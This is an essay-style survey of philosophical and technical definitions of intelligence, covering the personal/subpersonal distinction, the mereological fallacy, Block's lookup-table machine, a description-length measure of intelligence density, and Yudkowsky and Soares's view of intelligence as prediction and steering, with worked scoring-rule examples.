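In 1969 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two levels of explanation for what people do. A personal explanation refers to the whole person and what she feels, believes or wants, as in "She waved because she saw her friend." A subpersonal explanation refers to her brain and the events in her nervous system, such as an account of how her visual system found a face in the image and matched it to a stored record.

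In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson explains why the second sort was controversial. In the 1960s psychologists were dividing a person's ability, such as seeing depth, into smaller ones, such as telling inputs apart and evaluating information, and assigning each to a subsystem. They still described these smaller abilities in psychological terms, so each subsystem looked like a little person who discriminated, calculated or remembered. Dennett wanted to show that such explanations were real psychology and could connect everyday talk about people with the study of nerve cells.

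The distinction doesn't settle whether the visual system is intelligent. As Drayson stresses, it separates two kinds of explanation and leaves open how the things they describe are related. But it does help us avoid confusing claims about a person with claims about her visual system. For example, the visual system turns differences in brightness into edges in steps that scientists describe with complex equations. The person has no beliefs about those equations and cannot reason with them, so their difficulty is no evidence that she is good at mathematics.

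### The charge of a fallacy

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think it is a mistake to describe parts of the brain in psychological terms. A review of their 2003 book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of the scientists they criticise. Francis Crick wrote that the brain believes things, Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions, and Colin Blakemore that it knows things. Bennett and Hacker consider such claims senseless rather than false.

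The mistake of ascribing to a part something that only the whole can have is called the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven Misconceptions About the Mereological Fallacy*, concede that it is an incoherence and not strictly a fallacy, since a fallacy is an invalid argument.

*Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker, 2006) argues that an animal sees but its cortex does not, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. Bennett and Hacker reason that learning what "see" means includes learning what behaviour justifies saying that an animal sees something, such as moving closer for a better look, peering through a bush or leaping away from a predator. A brain cannot do any of these things, so they conclude that nothing it does could count as seeing.

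Their objection also applies to Helmholtz's unconscious inferences, if one takes these to be conclusions that the brain reaches. Researchers who accepted it would have to stop saying that the visual system draws a conclusion, but their experimental results would not change. Gilchrist and Rock's observers would still see the white tab turn dark grey when they closed one eye, and researchers could still study what happened in the brain.

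Bennett and Hacker allow that some psychological words apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. So we have to examine each word separately, and "intelligent" may not work like "flies", which applies to a plane but not to its engine. An engine does produce thrust, and some engines do this better than others. If intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems, a part could have it, just as an engine can produce thrust. But if it is the ability to pursue goals in many environments, it is more like flying.

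Bennett and Hacker face a harder case in patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' odd responses to pictures by saying that one half did not know what the other had seen. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut connection already explains as much as anyone can at present, and that talk of a half "knowing" something adds nothing. They may be right about the explanation, but if a patient's hand responds correctly to a picture that the patient denies having seen, it is awkward to say either that the patient saw it or did not.

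### Ever simpler agents

Dennett agreed that no part of the brain has a full belief, but suggested that a part might "sort of" believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead, much as a small child sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answered that the child can at least say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to his office, whereas a part of a brain cannot do even a rudimentary version of this. They also doubted that a "sort of" belief could explain anything.

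Subpersonal psychology faced a second charge, that it commits the homunculus fallacy. If a theory explains seeing by a homunculus, or little man, in the head who looks at a picture, it must then explain how he sees, and putting a smaller man inside him only repeats the problem. Drayson reports Dennett's answer that the regress stops if the theory replaces each intelligent agent with a team of less intelligent ones.

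In a much simplified scheme for recognising faces, one part finds faces in the image, another records the layout of the features, and a third compares this layout with stored ones. The part that finds faces contains edge detectors, which contain parts that compare the brightness of neighbouring points. Each comparison takes a single subtraction. Nobody would call a device that subtracts one number from another intelligent, so at that level there is no intelligent part left to explain.

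William Lycan, another American philosopher, built a theory of the mind on this picture, comparing a person to an institution with departments. In his theory, a person has a belief by having one or more departments in the right sort of state, much as a company has received an order once its sales department has recorded one.

The scheme shows how an intelligent system could consist entirely of unintelligent parts, but not where in the hierarchy intelligence begins. There may be no such point if intelligence comes in degrees. The whole visual system would then have more intelligence than an edge detector, and the subtracting device would have none.

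Carrie Figdor, a philosopher of science, sees no need for Dennett's "sort of". In a 2018 book she argues that scientists who apply psychological words to brains and their parts are speaking literally, and that mathematical models can justify this usage. Suppose the same equation describes how a person weighs two options before choosing and how activity builds up in a group of nerve cells until it triggers one response rather than another. On Figdor's view, the shared equation could be a reason to say that the cells decide in the same sense as the person, even though they cannot hesitate or look puzzled.

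Scientists have extended words like this before. People spoke of waves in water long before physicists found that sound behaves in a similar way. But shared mathematics doesn't always justify extending a word. The same equation describes a swinging pendulum and certain electrical circuits, but the circuits don't swing. Figdor's case therefore depends on whether the equation it relies on captures what matters about deciding.

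Scientists also may not always mean the organ itself when they say "the brain". The psychologist Chris Frith wrote that the brain uses a rule about sunlight to decide whether a shaded shape is hollow or bulging, the same ambiguity as in the grey disc example. His evidence was what readers see in a picture. "The brain decides" may here refer to the whole person, as "hands" in "all hands on deck" refers to whole sailors. If so, Frith's claim can be true even if no part of the person made a decision.

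### Parts that work for other parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI, describes intelligence in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) as "a supersystem composed of many mutually interdependent subsystems". Many of these subsystems are specialised for jobs inside the system rather than for skills in the outside world. He compares them to the heart. People need a heart to chase prey, but its function is to supply the body with oxygen, and they would die without it.

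If vision has a job of this kind, the number of problems it can solve alone is a poor measure of its importance, just as nobody judges a heart by what it can do outside the body.

Interdependence may also explain why people don't get credit for being able to see. Yudkowsky imagines that an eye needs five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each is present in 20 per cent of a population. If the genes vary independently, only one individual in 3,125 (0.2⁵) has all five. A system with many essential parts can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all of them. People notice the small differences between individuals and overlook the far larger set of abilities they share, such as sight.

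Yudkowsky thinks that the senses work inside thought mainly because people use them to imagine. He asks the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. When he tried it, he noticed a brief conflict between the flat triangle and the solid bulb, and then the imagined bulb became a pyramid. A glass pyramid would have sharp edges, and sharp glass is dangerous, so the edges became smooth. He estimates that this took less than a second. It drew on shape, material and past experience, and he made no conscious decisions.

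Yudkowsky offers the light bulb only as an illustration, but he also cites experiments showing that vivid mental images can leave afterimages like those from real objects, though weaker, and that imagining something activates the first visual area of the cortex. In cats, about ten times as many nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the relay that feeds it as run from the relay to the cortex. There was no agreed explanation for these return fibres when he was writing. He proposed that they let thought produce images by running the visual system in reverse.

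Such images would save a lot of memory. If one runner overtakes another on a straight track, she is now nearer the finish and further from the start than the other runner. A program could store this as a rule, along with many similar ones, but a person can picture the track and see that it is true.

Pylyshyn argued that mental images are abstract descriptions, not pictures in a visual medium. If he is right, vision might contribute less to thought than Yudkowsky supposed. Sight alone is also not essential to a mind in the way a heart is to a body, since people who have been blind from birth reason, plan and learn languages. Yudkowsky's position allows for this, because he holds that a mind needs a suitable set of senses, not necessarily the human ones. He suggested that an early AI might have a sense for the positions on a Go board, or one for computer code that would register two different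 programs as the same procedure.

The fact that an intelligent system needs a part doesn't settle whether that part is intelligent. People need their hearts, which aren't intelligent, but a string quartet needs its cellist, who may be an excellent musician on her own. The claim that vision lacks intelligence therefore needs separate support, which Yudkowsky draws from how vision works. He says that the visual cortex "knows" nothing, and that it behaves in ways that fit constant features of the world without holding beliefs about them.

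Colour vision is his best example. Measurements of daylight under 622 conditions of weather and time of day showed that it varies in roughly three independent ways. Human colour vision has three channels, the number needed to keep a surface looking the same colour as the light changes. A person's visual system can therefore correct for a red sunset without containing any knowledge about sunsets. This explanation resembles Pylyshyn's natural constraints. It is convincing for colour, but less so for cases in which perceived depth works like a premise, as in Gilchrist and Rock's experiment.

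### Simple parts and intelligent wholes

The reverse mistake is to deny that a whole is intelligent because none of its parts is. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor who walked inside would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception cannot come from mechanism.

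A system can do something that none of its parts can do alone. When a computer adds 21 and 16, each circuit handles single binary digits and none contains the sum, but the computer gets 37. In Edge's *The Computational Perspective*, Dennett says that Descartes and Leibniz had no idea how a physical system could understand anything, and that computation gave people their first workable ideas about the parts understanding might have. He also likes to quote an Italian newspaper's headline about his work, which Stone, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back by Daniel Dennett*, translates as "Yes, we have a soul. But it's made of lots of tiny robots!"

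The parts need no intelligent supervisor either. In traditional AI programs, a top-level controller assigned tasks, but Dennett told Tufts Now (2020) that there is "no traffic cop in your head". That doesn't explain how the nerve cells work together. Computation shows that simple parts can form a capable whole, but it doesn't show that every arrangement of them will, or that Leibniz was wrong about conscious experience.

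Bennett and Hacker's principle does not support Leibniz here, since they insist that wholes have abilities their parts lack. The same point answers the common objection that Stockfish "only" adds, multiplies and compares numbers, since a nerve cell does nothing more impressive. A better objection to calling Stockfish intelligent is that the whole program can do little besides play chess.

### Where the system ends

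Judging a system's intelligence requires deciding what belongs to the system. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, a person who loses her legs becomes less intelligent, because she can achieve fewer goals in most environments. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, an online essay, points out this odd consequence and proposes calling the ability to achieve goals competence instead. Competence depends on a system's senses, limbs, speed and memory as well as its intelligence. A company can be more competent than any individual without being more intelligent, since it acts through thousands of people.

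Money raises the same difficulty. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, another online essay, observes that a gift of ten billion dollars would greatly increase someone's ability to achieve goals without making them any smarter. It suggests measuring intelligence by dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it uses.

Dividing achievement by resources overcorrects. Suppose a woman with $1,000 scores 10 on some measure of achievement, which is 0.01 points per dollar. She then receives ten billion dollars, spends it all and scores 1,000. Her ratio is now 0.0000001, so by this measure the gift made her 100,000 times less intelligent. A better method would be to compare people who have equal resources, or to change one factor while holding the others fixed, as *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* recommends.

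The essay on money does not apply its own lesson to machines. It says that Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, would be helpless if someone dropped it in a lake. That is true, but Watson has no arms, so a fairer test would be to describe the lake to it and ask what a swimmer should do.

Legs and money are easy to exclude because losing them leaves a person's ability to learn and plan mostly unchanged. The senses are harder to classify. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* treats perception as part of the interface between a system and its environment, which would put vision outside what is being judged. Yudkowsky includes vision because people think with it. A compromise would count the eyes as interface and the visual cortex as part of the mind, but the retina also processes visual information. It has over 100 million light-sensitive cells but sends its output through only about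 a million nerve fibres, some of them from cells that already detect motion in a particular direction.

Where to draw the boundary of the system being tested depends on the purpose of the test. An employer testing whether an accountant can do the job should let her use her glasses and a spreadsheet. A psychologist testing her arithmetic should let her keep the glasses but not the spreadsheet, which would do the arithmetic for her. Comparing two systems can be misleading if the boundary is in a different place for each, as when a person has a notebook and a program doesn't.

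### The visual system as a part, and the classifier alone

When a person recognises her friend, her visual system does much of the processing. Both she and her visual system can be intelligent, in different senses. If intelligence means solving hard problems, the visual system can qualify even though it is only part of her mind, and the lightness experiments suggest that it solves some of these problems by a limited form of inference. If intelligence requires goals and the flexibility to pursue them, only the person has it. Under either definition, what she does next, such as remembering that she owes her friend money and crossing the road, doesn't count towards the visual system's intelligence.

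An image classifier that runs on its own is not part of an animal, so the mereological objection doesn't apply to it. Bennett and Hacker object to describing computers in psychological terms for a different reason. They hold that a computer no more calculates than a slide rule does, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. This objection concerns understanding and would apply equally to a machine with far wider abilities.

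Because the classifier stands alone, it also can't be important in the way Yudkowsky thinks the senses are, since it serves no wider thought. Engineers could install the same network in a self-driving car, where braking might depend on its labels. The car would do things the classifier could not, but the network's own abilities would not change.

Whether the classifier can learn depends on what counts as part of it. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* reserves the word "intelligence" for the process that builds and revises a system's models of the world, and notes that most current AI systems cannot update their weights after training. By that standard, the finished classifier is competent but not intelligent. If the training program counts as part of the system, then the system does learn, although engineers chose the photographs and people labeled them.

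## Definitions that count narrow competence as intelligence

A permissive definition of intelligence doesn't exclude the visual system for being narrow. On this view, intelligence is always intelligence at something, such as chess, French or recognising faces, and general intelligence is the same thing across more tasks. Deep Blue then counts as intelligent at chess, though less generally intelligent than Kasparov.

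The best argument for this view is that people are specialists too. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks. Most people can follow a quarrel between five relatives but can't hold a twenty-digit number in mind. If narrowness ruled out intelligence, people might not qualify either. It is also hard to say how many tasks would be enough to count as intelligent.

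Some researchers who classify AI systems also treat generality as a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an earlier scheme that sorted systems only into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels instead. A third-level agent works across domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic, and a fourth-level agent handles most domains of human thought.

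Breadth still matters, since a person can learn far more than a pigeon. One can also accept the permissive view and keep a stricter standard for general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) excludes narrow specialists from its working definition of general intelligence, but the permissive view doesn't claim that specialists have general intelligence.

### Intelligence relative to a concept

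*On the Definition of Intelligence* formalizes the permissive view by defining intelligence as "the ability, given entities exemplifying a concept, to generate entities exemplifying the same concept". An entity can be an image, a sentence, a design or an action. Given a horse as an example of transport, for instance, an intelligent system might generate a car.

To measure this ability, an evaluator chooses a set of judges, who may be people or programs. Each judge scores the original examples and the system's products between 0 and 1, and the evaluator finds the gap between each judge's two results. If the largest gap is no more than a chosen tolerance, ε, the system is "ε-intelligent" with respect to that concept.

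Suppose three judges score frames from Studio Ghibli films and a program's imitations of them. The first judge's scores average 0.90 for the originals and 0.85 for the imitations, the second's 0.80 and 0.78, and the third's 0.95 and 0.75. The result depends on the judge who is best at telling the two apart, in this case the third, whose averages differ by 0.20. The program therefore passes with a tolerance of 0.25 and fails with a tolerance of 0.10.

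The definition is broad enough to cover the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Human replies are the concept, and human judges are the evaluators. The definition also covers image classifiers, by treating a photograph and its label as one entity. It doesn't require learning, so a language model whose weights never change can qualify.

The definition also limits each judgement of intelligence to one concept. A machine that consistently translates more accurately than a person counts as more intelligent than that person at translation, whatever else it can't do. The paper gives the example of homing pigeons, which cannot write code or speak but can learn to recognise breast cancer. It reports that they reach up to 95 per cent accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training, and that four pigeons together perform "on par with specialist pathologists".

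### What the pigeons learned

The original study supports part of that description. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) used 144 images of breast tissue, half benign and half malignant, at three magnifications. A pigeon pecked at an image on a touchscreen and then chose a blue or yellow button. The correct button produced a food pellet.

Four birds trained on full-colour images, beginning with 24 at low magnification. Their accuracy rose from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 85 per cent in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in 24 new images and rewarded either answer to these, so that the birds could not learn from the test. The birds got 87 per cent of the familiar images and 85 per cent of the new ones right, so they had learned something about what cancer looks like and had not just memorised the pictures.

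The researchers trained four other birds on images with the colour differences removed and the brightness evened out. These birds also reached about 85 per cent in training, but only about 70 per cent on new images. The figure of 95 per cent comes from this group after further training on the images that had been new to them.

The comparison with pathologists has less support. Levenson and colleagues counted how many of the four birds judged each image malignant. They then calculated the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets more votes than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.99 for the group and 0.73 to 0.85 for individual birds. But by then the birds had trained on all these images for weeks, and no pathologists took the same test. Levenson and colleagues write that a trained pathologist would find the images easy.

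The pigeons failed at the harder task of telling benign from malignant lumps in mammograms, at which a panel of radiologists was about 80 per cent accurate. After 80 days of training, two birds reached about 80 per cent on the 20 images they had practised on, and two reached about 60 per cent. The birds had memorised the practice images, and the group's accuracy on new ones was 50 per cent on the first day and averaged 44 per cent over the next four.

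Whether the better birds were intelligent at this task depends on the choice of concept. They did fairly well if the concept is "these 20 images, correctly sorted", but failed if it is "malignant lump". *On the Definition of Intelligence* says that people select concepts that serve their needs, which favours "malignant lump", since doctors need to diagnose new patients. But it also says that a system relying on memory can qualify as intelligent if its outputs fit the concept, so a bird that had memorised every possible mammogram would count as highly intelligent at diagnosis.

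### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would handle conversation the way this bird would handle mammograms. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence in conversation is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for the whole hour.

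Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is copying each one's moves against the other. People who learned his method would stop taking the games as evidence of his intelligence, even though his moves were the same.

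The machine couldn't exist in practice. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of what intelligence is has to give the right answer for any logically possible machine. That reply is strong against someone who claims to be analysing what the word means, but weaker against someone who, following Carnap, offers a definition for its usefulness, because a definition can be useful without covering machines that no one could build. Block answers that nobody had given a reason to expect this definition to be useful.

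*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour is enough to show this, without appeal to its inner processes. However, Block designed the machine to reply as sensibly as a person would, so it is hard to say what in the conversation would show that it lacks intelligence.

Retrieval alone can't disqualify the machine, because people use it too. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that someone who knows single-digit products by heart is using a small lookup table. If she had memorised all the products of two- and three-digit numbers, she would not need to calculate them. Memory can replace computation, but the memory needed grows very fast.

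Some philosophers and computer scientists take this growth to be the important difference, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes. They argue that we could explain how a compact program held a good conversation only by supposing that it represented concepts and could learn and reason, whereas the giant table needs no such explanation. The paper calls the argument interesting but expresses reluctance to endorse it, because whether a program had a mind would then depend on its size.

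### Outputs per bit of description

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines a system's intelligence density as log₂N divided by C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify it. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other. A rock scores about zero because its responses are almost entirely predictable from one another.

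Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 15 is a small example. There are 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs. For addition, Choi counts one output per pair, so N is 256 and log₂N is 8. The largest sum is 30, which takes 5 bits to store, so a table of all the answers takes 256 × 5 = 1,280 bits. Its density is 8 / 1,280, or about 0.006.

An adding circuit works like addition on paper. One small unit adds a pair of digits and passes any carry to the next column, where an identical unit does the same. A standard unit has five logic gates, and Choi estimates that each gate takes about 4 bits to describe. Four units therefore take 80 bits, not counting the wiring, and the density is 8 / 80 = 0.1.

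| Size of each number | log₂N | Length of stored table | Density of table | Length of circuit | Density of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 8 | 1,280 bits | 0.006 | 80 bits | 0.1 |
| 8 bits | 16 | 589,824 bits | 0.00003 | 160 bits | 0.1 |
| 16 bits | 32 | about 73 billion bits | 0.0000000004 | 320 bits | 0.1 |

The table scores low because it needs a separate entry for every pair of numbers, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of digits. The circuit needs only one more unit for each extra digit.

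Choi still doesn't credit the circuit with knowing addition, because longer numbers need more hardware. In his terms, a system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of its independent outputs grows without limit. Written instructions for column addition pass this test. If the instructions took 200 bits, their density would be 0.04 for 4-bit numbers, 0.16 for 16-bit numbers and 10 for 1,000-bit numbers.

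Choi applies his measure to a version of Block's machine that stores a reply to every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The machine has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each, and its density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. It also fails the test for knowing, because longer conversations would need a bigger table. Choi's definition therefore excludes the machine, but *On the Definition of Intelligence* includes it, because the machine passes the Turing test and the paper's definition allows memorising. Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" also includes it, if holding a conversation is a hard problem.

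Block anticipated a similar move. He considered requiring an intelligent system to avoid an explosion in the resources it uses, and answered that this concedes his point, because it judges the system partly by what happens inside it. He is right, but this does little to weaken Choi's position, because Choi's definition already counts the contents of the machine.

Choi also counts outputs inconsistently. He counts input pairs for an adder but only the two possible outputs, 0 and 1, for a logic gate. If he counted distinct sums, the 4-bit example would have 31 outputs instead of 256. Both densities would fall by about two-fifths, so the circuit's would still be higher than the table's.

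A more serious problem is that C leaves out running time. A short program that chose chess moves by following every possible game to its end would count as knowing chess, even though it would take far too long to choose its first move. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* suggests that knowing something like Spanish or the rules of bridge means having a procedure that answers questions in a reasonable time. Adding that condition would improve Choi's definition.

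### The thermostat objection

Permissive definitions also seem to admit devices that nobody calls intelligent. A thermostat reliably produces behaviour that fits the concept "keeping this room at 20 degrees", and a pocket calculator does arithmetic more accurately than most accountants. *On the Definition of Intelligence* accepts such consequences. It holds that a simple program that solves calculus problems has extremely high intelligence in that domain, and it even counts a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence. Block remarks that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, the absurdity would refute it, even if nobody had a better definition.

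The usual defence is that a low degree of intelligence is not zero. Choi compares intelligence density to temperature, which every physical system has. Saying that ice has a temperature doesn't imply that it is hot. James Albus's scale, which began with the thermostat, relies on the same idea. This is a good answer to the paper-clip argument as long as the thermostat ranks near the bottom of the scale.

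Neither definition reliably gives a thermostat a low score. Under one, a thermostat that never makes a mistake gets the best possible score for its one concept. Under the other, Choi gives a single logic gate a density of 0.25, and a thermostat with two outputs and a short description could score nearly as high. He estimates that describing the brain takes about 10¹⁴ bits. If we judge the brain only on 100-word replies, as in his version of Block's machine, log₂N is about 1,300 and the density is about 10⁻¹¹, so the logic gate scores roughly 20 billion times higher.

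Choi responds that breadth lowers density, and that what matters is whether a system knows its domain. The brain does, but the gate doesn't because its domain can't grow. This ranks the brain above the gate again, but it gives up the comparison with temperature, since Choi says that the difference between memorising and knowing is not a matter of degree. It also doesn't exclude the calculator, whose rule for addition works for numbers of any length if it has somewhere to write the digits.

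A thermostat ranks below a person because the person can handle far more concepts. *On the Definition of Intelligence* allows for this by describing more general intelligence as covering a wider range of concepts. The reply that a thermostat has a low degree of intelligence therefore works only if breadth counts toward the degree, and anyone who accepts this concedes much of what critics of the permissive view wanted. Defenders of that view can still say that competence with one concept is a small amount of intelligence.

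They also need to explain what the word "intelligent" adds. If "intelligent at chess" only means "good at chess", "competent" would do just as well. Choi's answer is that an intelligent system gets many different results from a short description. This answer makes his definition the more informative of the two, despite its odd scores.

### How the test cases come out

The human visual system is intelligent under the concept-based definition, with respect to concepts such as a correctly recognised face. Choi rates the whole brain rather than vision separately, but his reasoning probably supports counting vision as intelligent too. People see scenes that no one has seen before, so the visual system can't be working from a table of stored scenes. Its method of using depth to judge lightness applies to any arrangement of surfaces, much as the rule for carrying applies to any column of digits.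 However, the retina limits how much detail a single glance can take in, so unlimited growth is an idealisation here.

An image classifier also qualifies under the concept-based definition if it labels new photographs accurately, but it does worse under Choi's definition. If it has 1,000 labels and 25 million 32-bit weights, then log₂N is about 10, C is 800 million, and the density is about 10⁻⁸. Its list of labels can't grow, so under Choi's definition it computes without knowing, even if it labels every new photograph correctly. This is a strange result for a definition that equates knowing with generalisation. Counting photographs instead of labels would raise the density, but the count would still be limited if the network accepts only images of a fixed size.

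Stockfish counts as intelligent at chess under the concept-based definition. Choi says chess engines know chess, but he assumes the board can grow while the program stays the same. Stockfish plays only on the standard 64 squares, so strictly its domain is fixed. Still, chess has far too many possible positions for the program to have stored a move for each.

A person qualifies as intelligent under both definitions for many concepts. She may need pencil and paper to multiply two long numbers, but Choi treats the paper as working space outside the system, so needing it doesn't count against her.

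## Intelligence as prediction and steering

Choi's measure depends on what a system contains, but intelligence can also be defined solely by the work a system does. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of AI far more capable than people. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they explain their definition of intelligence with a comparison to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and the muscles of a hamster in a wheel have very little in common inside, but they are all engines because each turns some other kind of energy into motion.

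Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, and they divide this work into prediction and steering. Prediction means assigning high probability to what one later observes. Steering means choosing actions that bring about the outcomes one prefers.

This definition is based on performance, so it has the same weakness as the others. Block's lookup-table machine would qualify because it would hold a sensible conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares don't mind if people define the word differently elsewhere, because they chose their definition to suit the claims in their book. Yudkowsky explained such a choice in *Optimization* (2008) by saying that if a machine wiped out humanity, it would be no comfort that the machine was "not really intelligent".

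### How to score a prediction

Suppose researchers train a program to forecast whether the sky will be blue or grey. They reward it with points equal to the probability it gave the actual outcome, and they require its probabilities to add up to 100 per cent so that it can't give high numbers to both. Suppose also that, given the program's evidence, the sky turns out blue eight times in ten.

If the program gives blue 80 per cent, it earns 0.8 points on blue days and 0.2 on grey ones, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it gives blue 100 per cent, it earns 1 point on blue days and nothing on grey ones, for an average of 0.8. This linear score therefore rewards false certainty. (The supplement has 0.64 for the honest forecast, which leaves out the grey days, but the argument still works.)

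The remedy is to score the program by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 100 per cent scores 0, 50 per cent scores −1, 25 per cent scores −2, and 0 per cent scores minus infinity.

| Probability given to blue | Average linear score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.76 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
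| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −1.34 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The linear score keeps rising as the program becomes more confident, but the logarithmic score is highest at 80 per cent. For any other frequency, the logarithmic score is also highest when the program's probability matches the frequency. If blue has probability p and the program gives it probability q, the average logarithmic score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope is proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p.

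Some other rules, such as squared error, also reward honesty, but only the logarithm both does this and gives the same total however one divides up the question. Suppose a program gives a blue sky a probability of 80 per cent, and gives dry ground 75 per cent if the sky is blue. It therefore gives the combination 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent. If the day is blue and dry, the two separate scores are −0.32 and −0.42, which add up to −0.74, the same score as for giving 60 per cent to the combination.

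Engineers usually train image classifiers with this score. A classifier assigns a probability to each label, and its score depends on the probability it assigned to the label a person gave the photograph. It therefore literally predicts the answer to one narrow question.

The human visual system is harder to score because it doesn't output probabilities. People simply see the shaded disc as a bump, which is the all-or-nothing answer that the linear score rewards. That doesn't mean vision predicts badly, because the amount a person would bet on the bump may show a degree of confidence that the disc's appearance doesn't.

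### Why good predictors agree and good steerers may not

Two systems that start from the same information and become very good at predicting will tend to make the same predictions, because they are predicting the same world. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a program that predicts the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. If the program does this well, it will predict blue, grey or black and never plaid, whatever technology it uses.

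This agreement covers only the kinds of cases that both systems have had to get right. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may agree on all of them but disagree about a kind of picture that neither was trained on. The score also doesn't determine which questions are worth asking. A farmer may look at the sky to predict rain, while a painter may look at it to predict how long the light will last.

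Skill at steering does not determine the goal, so two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled while pursuing opposite results. A strong chess player who wants to lose to her young nephew without his noticing uses much the same knowledge as she would to win, but an onlooker who assumed she wanted to win would think she was playing badly. Judging steering therefore requires knowing the goal as well as the facts, whereas a prediction can be judged from the facts alone. Parts of the skill are still useful for many goals, which is why an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where she will want to go.

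The difference between prediction and steering matters in practice because more data and computing power may correct a system's wrong forecasts, but they won't by themselves give it the goal its developers wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their division with a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows, roughly, that if an agent's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, one can describe the agent as maximising the average value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The theorem doesn't specify the function, so the agent can want anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the statistician Leonard Savage later derived an agent's beliefs from its choices as well.

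An agent that mixes up its beliefs and wants will waste something. In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they are sour. He has let a failure of steering change his prediction about how the grapes would taste. If a rabbit then offers to fetch them for next to nothing and the fox refuses, he has either passed up a bargain or, if he didn't want the grapes, wasted his energy jumping.

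These theorems concern how to describe an agent's behaviour and don't specify its internal workings. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, and that real AI systems don't have separate parts for predicting and steering. The theorems support distinguishing predicting from steering as kinds of work, but not the claim that a separate component does each.

### The stock market and Stockfish

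The supplement gives one example of a narrow system that predicts and one of a narrow system that steers. The first is the stock market, which predicts share prices over the short term. Today's price for Microsoft shares is a fairly good guide to tomorrow's, and a high price just before the company reports its earnings suggests that the report will be good. Prices are accurate because anyone who finds a mistake can make money by correcting it. An investor can sometimes know better than the market about one company, as Warren Buffett did when he invested in Bank of America during its troubles in 2011 and made 12 billion dollars in six years. Anyone who knew better about most companies would soon have a far larger fortune. Since nobody makes that kind of fortune, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that almost nobody knows better than the market about most shares.

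The market has no brain, but the people trading in it do, so it is a less exotic example than it seems. It shows that broadly capable people can form a system that does one narrow job, which is the reverse of simple parts forming a capable whole. Like the visual system, it supplies an estimate, and something else decides how to act on it.

Stockfish steers a chess game toward checkmating its opponent, and it succeeds whatever moves a human opponent plays, as long as nobody switches the program off.

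Yudkowsky hasn't always described chess programs this way. Two years after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in a message to a mailing list that its feat "cannot be compared to cognition" because it won by brute force. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott had called the machine a "little bit" intelligent because it knew a great deal about an extremely narrow area. Yudkowsky's two views are compatible, since the message was about how the machine chose its moves, whereas the later definition depends only on what the moves achieve.

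### A ladder from sensing to manipulating

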